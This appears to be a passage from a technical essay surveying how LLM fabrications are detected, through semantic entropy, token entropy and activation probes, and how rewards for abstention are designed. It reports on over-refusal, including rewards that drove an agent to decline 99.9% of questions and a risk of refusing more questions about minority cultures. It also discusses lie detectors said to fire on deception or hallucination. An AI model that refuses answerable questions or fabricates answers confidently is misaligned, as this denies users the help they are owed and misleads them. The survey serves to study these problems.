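Farquhar and colleagues tested six LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, on trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, search queries and simple mathematics. Semantic entropy separated right answers from wrong ones with an average AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for entropy based on exact wording.

They also adapted it to longer texts, using biographies that GPT-4 wrote of 21 people. A program split the biographies into 150 claims and wrote questions that each claim would answer. GPT-4 then answered each question three more times, and the program measured how closely the new answers and the original claim agreed. This method detected false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true.

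The method targets only wrong answers that change with irrelevant details, such as the random seed. One model, for instance, sometimes gave the right target for the drug sotorasib and sometimes a very similar wrong one. Farquhar and colleagues call these errors "confabulations", whereas Kim and colleagues' definition of the word covers errors that survive every rephrasing. Farquhar and colleagues say the method doesn't help with errors a model repeats, such as misconceptions from its training data.

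### Errors that repeat

Those repeated errors leave a large gap in detection. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) sampled 15 extra answers for each wrong answer and called an error self-consistent if all 16 meant the same thing. On four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, semantic entropy distinguished inconsistent errors from right answers with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92. For self-consistent errors, the AUROC was 0.36 to 0.54, which is about chance or worse.

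This is almost true by definition, because the researchers selected errors that didn't vary across samples, while some right answers do vary. More worryingly, larger models in the Qwen and Llama families made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly. As these models get larger, repeated sampling therefore misses a growing share of their errors.

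On trivia questions, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.91 for Qwen2.5 7B's inconsistent errors and 0.45 for its self-consistent ones. By a rough calculation, the overall AUROC would be about 0.80, close to the original result, if a quarter of a model's errors were self-consistent. If half were, it would be about 0.68.

Later results are indeed lower. Li, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenHalDet*, compared 16 ways of detecting errors on 17 datasets, with five samples per question for the methods that need them. These are the average AUROCs on question answering:

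| Signal | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Similarity between sampled answers | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| Token probabilities of one answer | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Stated confidence | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.64 |

The token probabilities of a single answer did at least as well as repeated sampling, with much less computation. But these results aren't directly comparable with those of Farquhar and colleagues in 2024. Li and colleagues used half as many samples, and some of their questions were multiple-choice or came with a passage to consult. Farquhar and colleagues had removed such passages to make the models confabulate more.

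The largest models also repeat many of their mistakes. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), three Claude models answered 48 hard multiple-choice science questions ten times each. Claude Opus 4.7 had an average self-consistency of 0.94, where 1 means complete agreement, but its most common answer was right only 58% of the time. Self-consistency was also a weaker guide to correctness for Opus 4.7 than for the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6 (a rank correlation of 0.44 against 0.74). With so few questions, these figures are imprecise, but the gap between Opus 4.7's self-consistency and its accuracy is too large to be due to chance. *Semantic Energy* (2025) reports that in some datasets, when all the answers to a question agreed, they were wrong nearly half the time.

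Evidence from the American law school admission test (LSAT) is mixed on whether repeated sampling can flag a model's errors. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) concludes that leading models' errors are deterministic because the models usually choose the same wrong option all five times, as GPT-5 did on both questions it got wrong in a 77-question test. But in a larger set of 1,037 questions, most of GPT-5's first-answer errors were unstable, so sampling could have flagged them. Its first answer was wrong about 28 times, and taking the majority of five answers corrected 18 of those errors.

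Agreement remains useful for AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026), GPT-5 agents succeeded on 86% of the tasks where their repeated runs were consistent and 53% of those where they weren't. But on the hardest tasks, 52 of 61 consistent results across four models were marked wrong, and the paper treats about 70% of these as genuine errors. It classed tasks as hard if the models got them right less than 40% of the time on average, so some of this pattern was inevitable.

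### What agreement leaves open

Repeated sampling can't tell an honest error from a fabrication if the model gives the same answer every time. These made-up cases show the difficulty:

| Question | Repeated answers | Semantic entropy | What the answer is |
|---|---|---|---|
| A private person's birthday | A different date each time | High | Guess |
| Is the Great Wall visible from the Moon? | Always "yes" | Zero | Honest error |
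| Who negotiated an obscure treaty? | Always "John Smith" | Zero | Fabrication |
| What is the capital of France? | Always "Paris" | Zero | Right |
| Name an animal that lives in the desert | Camel, scorpion, lizard | High | Right each time |

When a question has one correct answer, getting different answers each time it is repeated is good evidence that the model is guessing. Getting the same wrong answer each time is only weak evidence that the error was honest. A model that habitually fills gaps with a common name will answer "John Smith" as consistently as it states a well-learned fact, though it has no more grounds for that name than for a random one.

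How often a model gives an answer also differs from how likely that answer is to be right. Post-training often makes models overconfident, so a finished chatbot may give the same answer in nine samples out of ten when such answers are right only half the time. Simhi and colleagues found that a model may keep giving a wrong answer even when it has the information needed to answer correctly.

A second model can help to find repeated errors. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5 14B repeated the same wrong answer. The overlap would probably be larger if most of these errors came from myths that are common in training text, since different developers use much of the same text. But Llama was five times as large and may simply have learned more of the answers. Tan and colleagues suggest misconceptions in the training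 data and biases from later training as possible causes, and leave the question open. Disagreement between models can therefore expose an error without showing whether the first model had good grounds for it.

### Right answers that scatter

Varied answers can also make a model look as if it is guessing when it isn't. Farquhar and colleagues asked a model when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, and it sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". Both were right, but the year doesn't imply the exact day, so their method put the answers in separate groups and wrongly predicted a confabulation. *Beyond Semantic Equivalence* (2026) describes the same problem with "in the 1920s" and "in the early 20th century", and proposes considering how answers relate logically, not only whether they mean the same thing.

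The problem is worse when a question has several correct answers. If someone asks for one of the two main factions in the English Civil War and the model names each half the time, its semantic entropy is 0.69. The entropy is the same if the model splits evenly between 2 and 3 when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", although both answers are wrong.

*Why Don't You Know?* (2026) measured this effect with 539 sets of three related questions, which human annotators checked. In each set, one question had a single answer, one accepted any of several answers, and one lacked information the model needed. The researchers scored each signal by how much accuracy improved as they discarded the answers it marked most uncertain, with 0 for discarding at random and 1 for discarding all the wrong answers first. Averaged over five models, including GPT-4.1, semantic entropy scored 0.59 on questions with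 a single answer and 0.43 on those with several.

Ambiguous questions had the opposite effect on the measured uncertainty. The models often picked one interpretation and answered it consistently when they should have asked what the user meant. Semantic entropy scored 0.44 on a mix of these questions and the single-answer ones. Switching to token probabilities didn't solve either problem, as those scores fell by similar amounts.

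A grader that uses spread as evidence of guessing therefore needs to know whether the question has one answer.

### Entropy at each token

A single answer also contains evidence of doubt, provided that the grader can see the model's probabilities. At each step the model gives every possible next token v a probability p(v), and the entropy at that step is

H = −Σ p(v) ln p(v)

Token entropy is zero if one token has all the probability and high if many tokens are about equally likely. The usual score for a whole answer is the average entropy over its tokens.

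The average entropy per token mixes uncertainty about facts with the predictability of ordinary phrasing. Suppose a model spreads its probability evenly over 365 birthdays, so its total entropy over the date is 5.9 nats. If it answers with only the date, which takes two tokens, the average is about 3. If it puts the date in a 20-token sentence and is certain of all the remaining tokens, the average falls to 0.3, although the model knows no more about the birthday.

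Mason and Anand tested per-token entropy on 800 answers from four small models. Entropy separated questions with a known answer from unanswerable ones, such as questions about invented people or future events, with a pooled AUROC of 0.757. That figure doesn't measure how well entropy separates right answers from wrong ones, let alone fabrications from honest errors.

In their experiment with limited checking, entropy was a better guide than length to which answers to check. Without checks, 75.8% of the replies were acceptable, and the table gives the percentage after checking:

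| Share of answers checked | Chosen by length | Chosen by entropy | Entropy plus citation lookup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 79.2% | 81.7% | 81.1% |
| 20% | 82.8% | 86.7% | 87.7% |
| 30% | 87.6% | 90.2% | 91.8% |

When only 10% of the answers were checked, the smallest share tested, using entropy to choose them improved the result by 5.9 points. If every error found counts as fixed, this means about 59% of the chosen answers were wrong, compared with 24% of answers chosen at random. Entropy is useful for deciding which answers to check when time is limited, but it would be a poor basis for penalising individual answers.

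Whether fabrications have higher or lower entropy is less clear than the scores suggest. One of Mason and Anand's charts shows higher entropy for plausible fabrications than for known facts, but the caption of another describes fabricated responses as having lower entropy. A model that has learned to say "I don't know" will also often say it with low entropy, much like a familiar fact, so a grader should separate refusals from answers before comparing their scores.

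### Fluent inventions

Mason and Anand report that the signal reverses for citations, with invented references having lower entropy than real ones. They say this is because a model can easily produce something in the format "Smith et al., 2024", whereas a real reference requires specific details that are harder to predict. The size of the effect is unknown, because they give no separate AUROC for this reversal and their list of test questions includes 25 about invented references but no matching set about real ones.

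An invented reference could plausibly have low average entropy even if the model chose the surname almost at random. In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) tracked the entropy of Qwen3 models through long answers and found that it rose sharply at the first unsupported claim, then fell by half within one token. Once a model has written an invented surname, that name becomes part of the text it is continuing, and what follows may be easy to predict. In a reference, most of the tokens after the surname are punctuation, initials and familiar title words.

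Repeated sampling had a similar weakness. Chakrabarti found that semantic entropy was about 30% lower for unsupported claims that directly followed another unsupported claim than for the first in a run, and these later claims were nearly four times as common. A detector might therefore flag an invented author but miss the invented biography that follows. Using the highest entropy in an answer instead of the average may help, and Mason and Anand found that this worked better for some large models. For citations, they recommend checking whether the reference exists, and they report this check in the last column of their results.

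### Services that show only text

Many commercial services don't show token probabilities. According to Mason and Anand, early services for developers did, but the most advanced models now typically return only text. Some services still list the five most likely tokens at each step. Mason and Anand used these lists to test five more models, including DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick, and separated answerable from unanswerable questions with AUROCs between 0.65 and 0.88.

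A developer training its own model has the full token probabilities, and recording their entropy adds about 2.4% to the computation needed to generate an answer. An outside evaluator often has to rely on repeated answers, as Farquhar and colleagues did with GPT-4 because it did not provide token probabilities at the time. Generating ten answers takes roughly ten times as much computation as generating one, and using another model to group them by meaning takes more.

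## What a model's internal activity reveals

Token entropy uses only a model's final output, its probabilities for the next token. The model computes those probabilities by passing each token through dozens of layers, each of which produces a list of numbers called activations. Anyone who runs the model can record the activations, and they might reveal a guess that repeated sampling misses because the model gives the same answer every time.

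The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier that takes the activations and predicts a label such as "this answer is wrong".

### Building and testing a probe

The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability:

probability that the answer is wrong = 1/(1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Here h is the list of activations at one layer and one token, w is the list of weights and b is a constant. A total of 0 gives a probability of 50%, and a total of 2 gives 88%. Building a probe takes four steps:

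1. Collect answers and record the model's activations, often at the last token of each answer.
2. Label each answer right or wrong, using an answer key or a web search.
3. Adjust the weights until wrong answers get high probabilities and right ones get low probabilities.
4. Test the probe on answers that played no part in the third step.

Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, did this with three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and three datasets. They split each dataset into five parts and tested on each part in turn after training on the other four. Such a probe has about 4,000 weights, enough to fit coincidences in a few thousand examples, so they also penalised large weights.

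A probe's performance also depends on the layer it reads. The best single layer was the 14th for Llama, the 16th for Mistral and the 18th for Qwen. Choosing a layer by its test score would inflate the result, so Lee and colleagues chose the five best layers using only the training data and averaged their probes, which gave an AUROC of 0.954. A single probe on the best layer reached 0.952, and none of 12 more complex classifiers clearly beat it.

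Much of the signal lay along a single direction, found by subtracting the average activations for true text from the average for false text. A score along that direction alone had an AUROC of 0.83. When the researchers removed the direction from the data, detection fell to chance.

However, the models in this experiment read prepared true and false responses instead of writing their own. The high scores show that activations differ between true and false text, but not what happens when a model invents something. Lee and colleagues limit their claims to this setting. They also found that the directions for different datasets were at right angles, so a probe that relied on one dataset's direction would be of little use on another.

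### Long answers and new subjects

A long answer can mix true and invented details, so one label for the whole answer isn't enough. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues labelled individual names, dates and citations in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025). They asked models about famous people, court cases, scientific references and many other topics, and told them to include as many specific details as possible. Claude 4 Sonnet then searched the web for each detail and marked it as supported, not supported or impossible to verify. The researchers counted the last two as fabricated.

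The linear probe scores every token and gives each name or date the highest score among its tokens, because only part of it may be wrong, such as the last digits in "born in 2002". On long answers from Llama 3.3 70B, the probe had an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.71 for semantic entropy adapted to long text. Adding small trainable parts to the model's layers raised the probe's AUROC to 0.90. The probe needs almost no extra computation and can flag a detail as the model writes it.

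A person who checked 50 of the labels agreed with only 84%. In passages where the researchers had planted errors, the labelling program caught 81% of the errors but also flagged 16% of the unchanged details. Details that the program could neither confirm nor refute counted as fabricated, so the probe may have partly learned to recognise obscure facts.

These probes worked on new material better than Lee and colleagues' results might suggest, perhaps because the training questions were varied. Probes trained on long answers worked well on short trivia questions, though not the other way round. They also detected wrong answers to mathematics problems, although the training labels covered only details such as names and dates.

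Probes trained on one model could also detect fabrications in text written by another. This is useful in practice, but it makes the signal harder to interpret. The probed model's activations depend only on the text, so they can't record whether the model that wrote it was guessing. They may reflect, for example, whether a name and a date usually go together. A probe can therefore be good at finding false details without measuring anything about how the other model produced them.

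### A familiar name without the facts

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model released in October 2024, comes to answer or decline. They built a more readable approximation of parts of the model, with 30 million "features", each of which tends to become active for a recognisable kind of text, such as sports or first names. They traced which features strengthened or weakened others, then altered those features in the original model to test what they had found.

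When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model apologised and said it had no definite record of him. A group of "can't answer" features appears to be active by default whenever a user asks a question, and features for unfamiliar names strengthen it. When the question was about Michael Jordan, features for known names and known answers suppressed that group, and the model answered "Basketball".

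When the researchers then artificially activated the "known answer" features in the Batkin question, the model named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. When they suppressed the same features in the Jordan question, it sometimes replied with words such as "Hypothetical".

This pathway can fail when a model recognises a name but lacks the facts. When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude 3.5 Haiku named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper he didn't write. Some of the "known" features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan. When the researchers suppressed these features strongly enough, the model declined to answer. It declined without intervention when asked about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher and one of the study's authors.

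The experiments support this explanation, but Lindsey and colleagues think it is incomplete. Activating the "unfamiliar name" features wasn't enough to make the model refuse the Jordan question, and most interventions had to be much stronger than the features' natural activity. The tracing method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The study also covers only a handful of questions and one model, which is now two years old.

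Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, found a similar pattern in two other models, using 12,293 facts. They blocked the path by which information about the subject's name reaches the end of the sentence, and measured how much the model's predictions changed. They classed a wrong answer as driven by an association with the name if blocking the path changed the predictions more than it did for the average right answer. One example is the claim that Barack Obama was born in Chicago, a city closely linked with him. A birthplace invented for an obscure person usually depended much less on the name.

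For Llama 3 8B, the results varied greatly with how many people looked up the subject on Wikipedia:

| Subject's popularity | Right | Wrong, weak link to the name | Wrong, strong link to the name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest group | 5% | 94% | 1% |
| Highest group | 52% | 34% | 14% |

Detectors separated right answers from weakly linked errors with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.93, but for strongly linked errors the AUROC was only 0.48 to 0.69. About 16% of Llama's errors were strongly linked, so the AUROC for all its errors together would be roughly 0.85. Even with that overall AUROC, the detectors would be little better than chance on about one error in six, and on a larger share of errors about famous subjects.

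Training the model to refuse had the same weakness. The model learned to refuse 82% of the questions that had produced weakly linked errors, but only 33% of those that had produced strongly linked ones. Cheang and colleagues conclude that activations mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something associated with the subject, not whether the answer is true.

The study didn't look for Anthropic's "can't answer" features, but its results fit the idea that a familiar name can make an error resemble genuine recall. Its categories don't match guesses and honest errors, though, because blocking the name doesn't measure the probability the model assigned to its answer. The cut-off is also an average for right answers, so some right answers must fall below it, and a weak link between the name and the answer doesn't prove that the model was guessing.

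### Whether the model had the answer

Researchers can also train a probe to predict why an answer is wrong. Simhi and colleagues trained linear classifiers to sort answers into three groups: errors caused by missing knowledge (HK−), errors made despite knowledge (HK+), and right answers. They used up to 1,000 examples from each group, with 70% for training and the rest for testing.

The classifiers were right 60–70% of the time when wrong example answers had provoked the HK+ errors and about 50% of the time with the milder prompts, compared with 33% for random sorting. The activations therefore contain some information about whether the model had the answer, but not enough to judge an individual error.

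The equal groups also make the task easier than it would be in use. On trivia questions, only about one in ten of Llama's errors were errors despite knowledge (HK+). Suppose a classifier correctly sorts 70% of each kind of error. Out of 100 errors, it would correctly label 7 of the 10 HK+ errors, but it would also label 27 of the 90 HK− errors as HK+. Only 7 of the 34 errors it labelled HK+, about a fifth, would be labelled correctly.

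Simhi and colleagues built a separate dataset for each model because models differ in what they know and, even more, in where they fail. They measured the overlap in two models' knowledge by dividing the number of questions both knew by the number at least one knew. This overlap was about 0.8 on TriviaQA and 0.6 on Natural Questions. For HK+ errors, which a model makes despite knowing the answer, the overlap on questions both models knew was only 0.1 to 0.36. When one model makes such an error, another therefore often answers the same question correctly.

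The more common approach is to attach a right answer and a plausible wrong one to each question and use the same set for every model. These labels show which answers are false, but not which errors a given model would make or whether it knew the right answer. Classifiers trained on this shared set were always worse at finding HK+ errors (wrong answers from a model that knows the right one) than classifiers trained on the model's own answers.

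Classifiers trained on the model's own answers could also predict HK+ errors from the question alone, before the model had written anything. The generic classifiers did no better than chance at this, because every question in a generic set appears with both a right and a wrong answer and so can't predict the label.

This seems to conflict with Obeso and colleagues' success in moving probes between models, but the two teams probably looked for different kinds of error. A probe for fabrications, such as invented court cases, can work across models because these can register as suspicious in many models. Failure to recall a known fact depends on the particular model and prompt, so a probe for it may not transfer.

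In *HACK*, Simhi and colleagues checked their knowledge labels by steering, or altering a model's activations while it answers. Like better prompting, steering should mainly correct errors a model makes despite knowing the answer (HK+), not errors it makes because it doesn't know (HK−). It corrected up to 22% of HK+ errors and less than 8% of HK− errors. The researchers also trained probes specifically to catch high-certainty HK+ errors, and these did 1–5% better than general-purpose methods. But even a perfect detector of HK+ and HK− errors wouldn't identify guesses, since a model can make either kind of error with high certainty.

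### The claim about deception

In his Astral Codex Ten essay on shameless guesses, Scott Alexander writes that researchers have seen models activate features related to deception while hallucinating, and so fail a lie detector test. He takes this as evidence that the model is guessing and knows its answer is probably wrong.

Alexander is probably referring to an experiment in *Representation Engineering* (2023), a paper by Dan Hendrycks, the Center for AI Safety and a large group of academics. He discussed it in an earlier Astral Codex Ten post, *The Road To Honest AI*, where he wrote that the internal pattern representing honesty goes down whenever models hallucinate.

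The researchers gave a model true statements with an instruction to be either honest or dishonest. They found a direction in its activations that separated the two instructions with over 90% accuracy on new examples. To build a lie detector, they reversed the honesty score and summed it across the middle 20 layers at each token.

The researchers then noticed that the detector also responded to hallucinations. They report this in a single sentence of the section on lie detection, without a score or false-alarm rate, and leave a comprehensive evaluation to later work. Their observation therefore supports a much weaker claim than Alexander's "whenever".

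One of their examples suggests that the detector may respond to low confidence. In an imaginary classroom, a student who got a D− has to tell a teacher the grade. The model truthfully answered "D−", but the detector showed some dishonesty at that point. The model had given D a probability of 39.8% and C 37.3%, with most of the rest split between A and B. The researchers interpret this as a potential for dishonesty, but it is also consistent with the model being unsure which grade to write. When a model invents a birthday, the probabilities are spread even more widely.

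The detector also responded when the model merely discussed lying, for example in a phrase about a grade being high enough to raise suspicion, so it may track deception as a topic. It could also track role-play, because an instruction to be dishonest is an instruction to play a part. Or it could track fiction, because lies and short stories both contain untrue statements.

A later experiment has the same ambiguity. In *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025) strengthened and weakened features related to deception and role-play in Llama 3.3 70B, mainly to test whether this changed the model's claims to be conscious. One of the features was labelled as the assistant playing a character. Changing the features also changed the model's accuracy on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions.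 The features can therefore affect whether answers are true, but the researchers didn't record them while the model was fabricating.

A confident fabrication can't decide between these explanations, because all of them predict a response. Other kinds of text could:

| Text | If the detector tracks deception | If it tracks low confidence | If it tracks fiction or role-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented birthday stated as fact | High | High | High |
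| "I'm not sure, but perhaps 15 June" | Low | High | Low |
| A lie that the user dictates word for word | High | Low | High |
| A well-known fairy tale | Low | Low | High |

If low confidence turned out to be the explanation, it would fit Alexander's decision to call these answers guesses instead of lies.

When a probe and a model's own output disagreed about whether a statement was true, some researchers concluded that the model was lying. Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) studied these disagreements and found that in many cases the probe did better because it was better calibrated on answers the model was uncertain about.

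Better lie detectors may not resolve the question soon. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. Fabrications are especially hard to label because it is disputed whether they are deceptive. Anthropic notes that in earlier tests, detectors trained on one type of lie failed to detect other types, possibly because researchers trained them on lies that the models hadn't produced themselves.

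Breaking activations into more readable features hasn't clearly improved deception detection either. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) compared such features with ordinary activations at one layer of Gemma 2 27B. On most datasets, the features performed about as well or slightly worse.

### Predicting an error and identifying a guess

Most of these probes are trained on labels that mark answers as true or false, regardless of whether the model was guessing. Even a perfect probe of this kind would flag a firmly held misconception and pass a birthday that the model guessed correctly. A penalty based on the probe's score would therefore penalise the honest error but not the lucky guess.

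Other labels are better suited to a penalty on guessing. Obeso and colleagues describe earlier probes that predict semantic entropy from a model's activations, with somewhat lower accuracy than sampling the answers. These probes estimate how much a model's answers would vary, whether or not they are right. But like semantic entropy itself, they would miss a fabrication that the model repeats every time.

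To show that a model treated an answer as a guess, researchers would need to find an internal signal that tracks the model's own probability of being right, among both right and wrong answers. They would also need to show that changing the signal changes whether the model answers, hedges or declines. None of these studies showed both. The Anthropic experiments showed the second for a few questions, but with features for familiar names and known answers, which aren't the same as a probability.

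Without such evidence, a detector could misclassify the invented authorship in the Karpathy example as an honest error. The model recognised his name, which weakened the features that normally lead it to decline. A detector relying on those features would therefore pick up less doubt than in the Batkin question.

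## Setting the penalty by an estimate of what the model knew

The most direct way to penalise fabrication more than honest error is to give the grader a detector that labels each wrong answer as a guess or an honest error, and to deduct more points for guesses. The detector could use disagreement between repeated answers or a probe, but either method will sometimes mislabel answers, and those mistakes change which answers are worth giving.

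### Two penalties and an imperfect detector

Suppose a right answer scores 1 point, an abstention 0, an honest error -0.5 and a wrong guess -9. If a detector always tells honest errors from wrong guesses, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining when the chance of being right is above 0.33 for answers that would count as honest errors if wrong, and above 0.90 for guesses.

Now suppose the detector catches 80% of wrong guesses but also mislabels 20% of honest errors as guesses. The average penalties become

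wrong guess: 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 7.3

honest error: 0.2 × 9 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 2.2

These put the thresholds at 0.88 and 0.69. A model with decent grounds for an answer and a 60% chance of being right gains 0.40 points on average by answering with the perfect detector, but loses 0.28 with the imperfect one. With the imperfect detector it should therefore abstain, even though the lighter penalty was meant to protect this kind of answer.

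| Guesses caught | Honest errors mislabelled | Threshold for guesses | Threshold for honest answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0.90 | 0.33 |
| 95% | 5% | 0.90 | 0.48 |
| 90% | 10% | 0.89 | 0.57 |
| 80% | 20% | 0.88 | 0.69 |
| 70% | 30% | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.83 | 0.83 |

As the detector gets worse, the threshold for guesses hardly moves, but the threshold for honest answers rises quickly. Missing a few guesses makes little difference because the penalty for the rest is so large. Mislabelling honest errors matters more because each percentage point mislabelled adds 0.085 to an average penalty that starts at only 0.5. The answer with a 60% chance of being right is worth giving only if the detector mislabels fewer than about 12% of honest errors. A smaller gap between the penalties would reduce the effect of mislabelling. If a wrong guess lost 3 points instead of 9, the honest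 threshold with the 80% detector would be 0.50.

Whether unequal penalties are better than a fixed one depends on which fixed penalty they replace. With the 80% detector, the unequal penalties are lighter on honest errors and heavier on guesses than any fixed penalty between 2.2 and 7.3. A developer who used them instead of a fixed penalty of 3, which has a threshold of 0.75, would get back the honest answers with confidence between 0.69 and 0.75. But for unequal penalties to be lighter on honest errors than a fixed penalty of 1, the detector would have to mislabel fewer than 6% of those errors.

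However, a fixed penalty of 2.2 also has a threshold of 0.69, so it discourages every answer with a lower chance of being right, without any detector. The detector only adds a deterrent to "guesses" with a 69–88% chance of being right, which are hardly guesses. For a calibrated model, even a perfect detector adds nothing. If a guess is any answer with less than a 50% chance of being right, penalties of 9 for wrong guesses and 0.5 for other errors make the model answer exactly when its chance is above 50%, and a fixed penalty of 1 does the same.

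A detector can therefore help only if the model misjudges how likely it is to be right. Suppose a model gives its invented citations an 80% chance of being real, but only 10% of them exist. If it is told that each error loses 2.2 points, it will include them. If it expects the detector to catch most of them, it should leave them out, because the threshold for answering is then 88%. But to expect that, it needs some sign of which citations the detector will catch, and it could have used the same sign to lower its 80% estimate.

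In reinforcement learning, the model can learn from results instead. The invented citations average −1.88 points each under the fixed penalty of 2.2 and −6.47 with the detector. Both rewards discourage inventing citations, and the detector does so more strongly, but it also wrongly penalises some honest answers.

### Rewarding abstention by the model's success rate

The closest published methods estimate how well the model can answer each question and adjust the reward for abstaining to match, rather than labelling individual wrong answers. Raising the reward for abstaining on a hard question works much like raising the penalty for answering it wrongly, because only the differences between the scores matter.

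Wei and colleagues tried a version of this in TruthRL. On training questions that the model had got wrong in all 256 attempts beforehand, abstaining earned 1 point and any other response lost 1. They described this variant as exploratory and kept the plain reward of +1, 0 and −1 as their default.

Results from before training go out of date as the model improves. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *KARL*, instead used the eight answers that GRPO samples for each question anyway:

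| Group of eight | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one right answer | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| No right answer | – | −1 | +1 |

Requiring only one right answer is a lenient test of knowledge. If a model has a 10% chance of being right on each attempt, at least one of eight attempts will be right 57% of the time, and abstaining is then penalised as much as an error. If we ignore GRPO's division by the spread of rewards and assume that the other seven attempts are all answers, the model does better to answer whenever its chance of being right is above roughly 20%. Under TruthRL's plain reward, the threshold is 50%.

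The group size matters for the same reason. With groups of four, the method misses knowledge the model has more often than with groups of eight. Llama 3.1 8B, one of the two models Gao and colleagues trained, got 32% of questions right with groups of four and 43% with groups of eight, and abstained on 57% and 41% respectively. Groups of 16 did no better than groups of eight.

Early in training, most of the groups that affect abstention contain only wrong answers and abstentions, which pushes the model towards abstaining on every question. So Gao and colleagues split training into two stages. In the first, half the questions use an ordinary reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, so the model learns nothing from such groups. In the second, all questions use the new reward. When they used the ordinary reward for every question in the first stage, the model stopped abstaining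 and never started again, because it no longer produced any abstentions to reward.

They trained two models on 19,200 questions from Natural Questions. On other questions from the same set, the results were:

| | Llama 3.1 8B: right | Wrong | Abstained | Qwen2.5 7B: right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 38.7% | 55.3% | 6.0% | 23.0% | 44.5% | 32.5% |
| Correctness only | 56.3% | 43.7% | 0% | 37.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
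| TruthRL | 34.9% | 11.5% | 53.6% | 11.9% | 5.1% | 83.0% |
| KARL | 42.7% | 16.7% | 40.6% | 26.3% | 24.2% | 49.5% |

Compared with the untrained models, KARL gave more right answers and far fewer wrong ones, while TruthRL's reward did not improve both in these tests. KARL also scored highest on a combined measure of reliability that Gao and colleagues took from earlier work. The choice between KARL and TruthRL is less clear if errors carry a stated penalty. With Llama, KARL gave 7.8 more right answers per 100 questions than TruthRL and 5.2 more wrong ones, so it scores higher overall if the error penalty is below 1.5. With Qwen, it gave 14.4 more right and 19.1 more wrong, so the penalty would have to be below about 0.75. One would expect this pattern from a reward with a low answering threshold.

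The difficulty of the training questions mattered too. After training on questions that Llama already got right about 90% of the time, it abstained on only 0.5% of the test questions and got 51% wrong.

### Questions that need a search

*To Answer or to Abstain* applies the idea to search agents, models that look things up over several steps before they answer. Declining is much less work than searching, so an agent can easily learn to give up early. The researchers first measured how often an agent trained without abstention got each question right. Call that share p. A right answer earns 1, a wrong one 0, and the basic reward for abstaining is

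R = 1 − max(p, 0.05)^γ

The exponent γ, which they call the "courage" factor, lies between 0 and 1. If γ is 1, the reward for abstaining is 0.9 on a question that the agent gets right 10% of the time and 0.2 on one that it gets right 80% of the time, and the agent should answer when its chance of being right is above 50%. Lowering γ to 0.2 cuts those rewards to 0.37 and 0.04 and lowers the threshold for answering to about 25%.

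A second part of the formula corrects R during training. Let E be the proportional difference between how often the agent refuses in a batch and how often the estimates say it should. The reward for abstaining is then

R − (E/E_max)(R + 1) if it refuses too often

R − E(1 − R) if it refuses too rarely, when E is negative

E_max is the value of E when the agent refuses everything, in which case abstaining earns −1. If the agent never refuses, abstaining earns +1.

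The experiments used Qwen2.5 7B with a Wikipedia search tool and three sets of questions that each require several facts. These results are for agents that had first imitated 5,000 successful searches by a stronger model:

| Reward for abstaining | Refused | Right, of all questions | Right, of those answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2% | 55.2% | 55.9% |
| Fixed at 0.2 | 23.9% | 48.8% | 64.9% |
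| By question, γ = 0.25 | 22.5% | 50.9% | 66.4% |
| Fixed at 0.4 | 33.8% | 46.9% | 70.8% |
| By question, γ = 0.5 | 30.6% | 48.4% | 69.9% |

At similar refusal rates, the two kinds of reward performed similarly, with the question-dependent one slightly ahead. The difference was much larger for agents that skipped the imitation stage. A fixed reward of 0.05 made the agent refuse 99.9% of questions, while the question-dependent reward with γ at 0.2 led to 25% refusals and 46% right answers. But this comparison changes both parts of the formula at once. The correction for excess refusals may have prevented the near-total refusal, with the estimates for individual questions contributing much less.

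The researchers also warn that tying the reward to past success could teach an agent to refuse questions about minority cultures and less widely spoken languages more often, because models tend to know less about them.

### When the new reward leaves the threshold alone

Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TIAR*, estimate p as the share of the group's attempted answers that are right, and give an abstention a reward of 1 − 2p. An error still scores −1. They derive 1 − 2p as the expected loss that abstaining avoids minus the expected gain it gives up.

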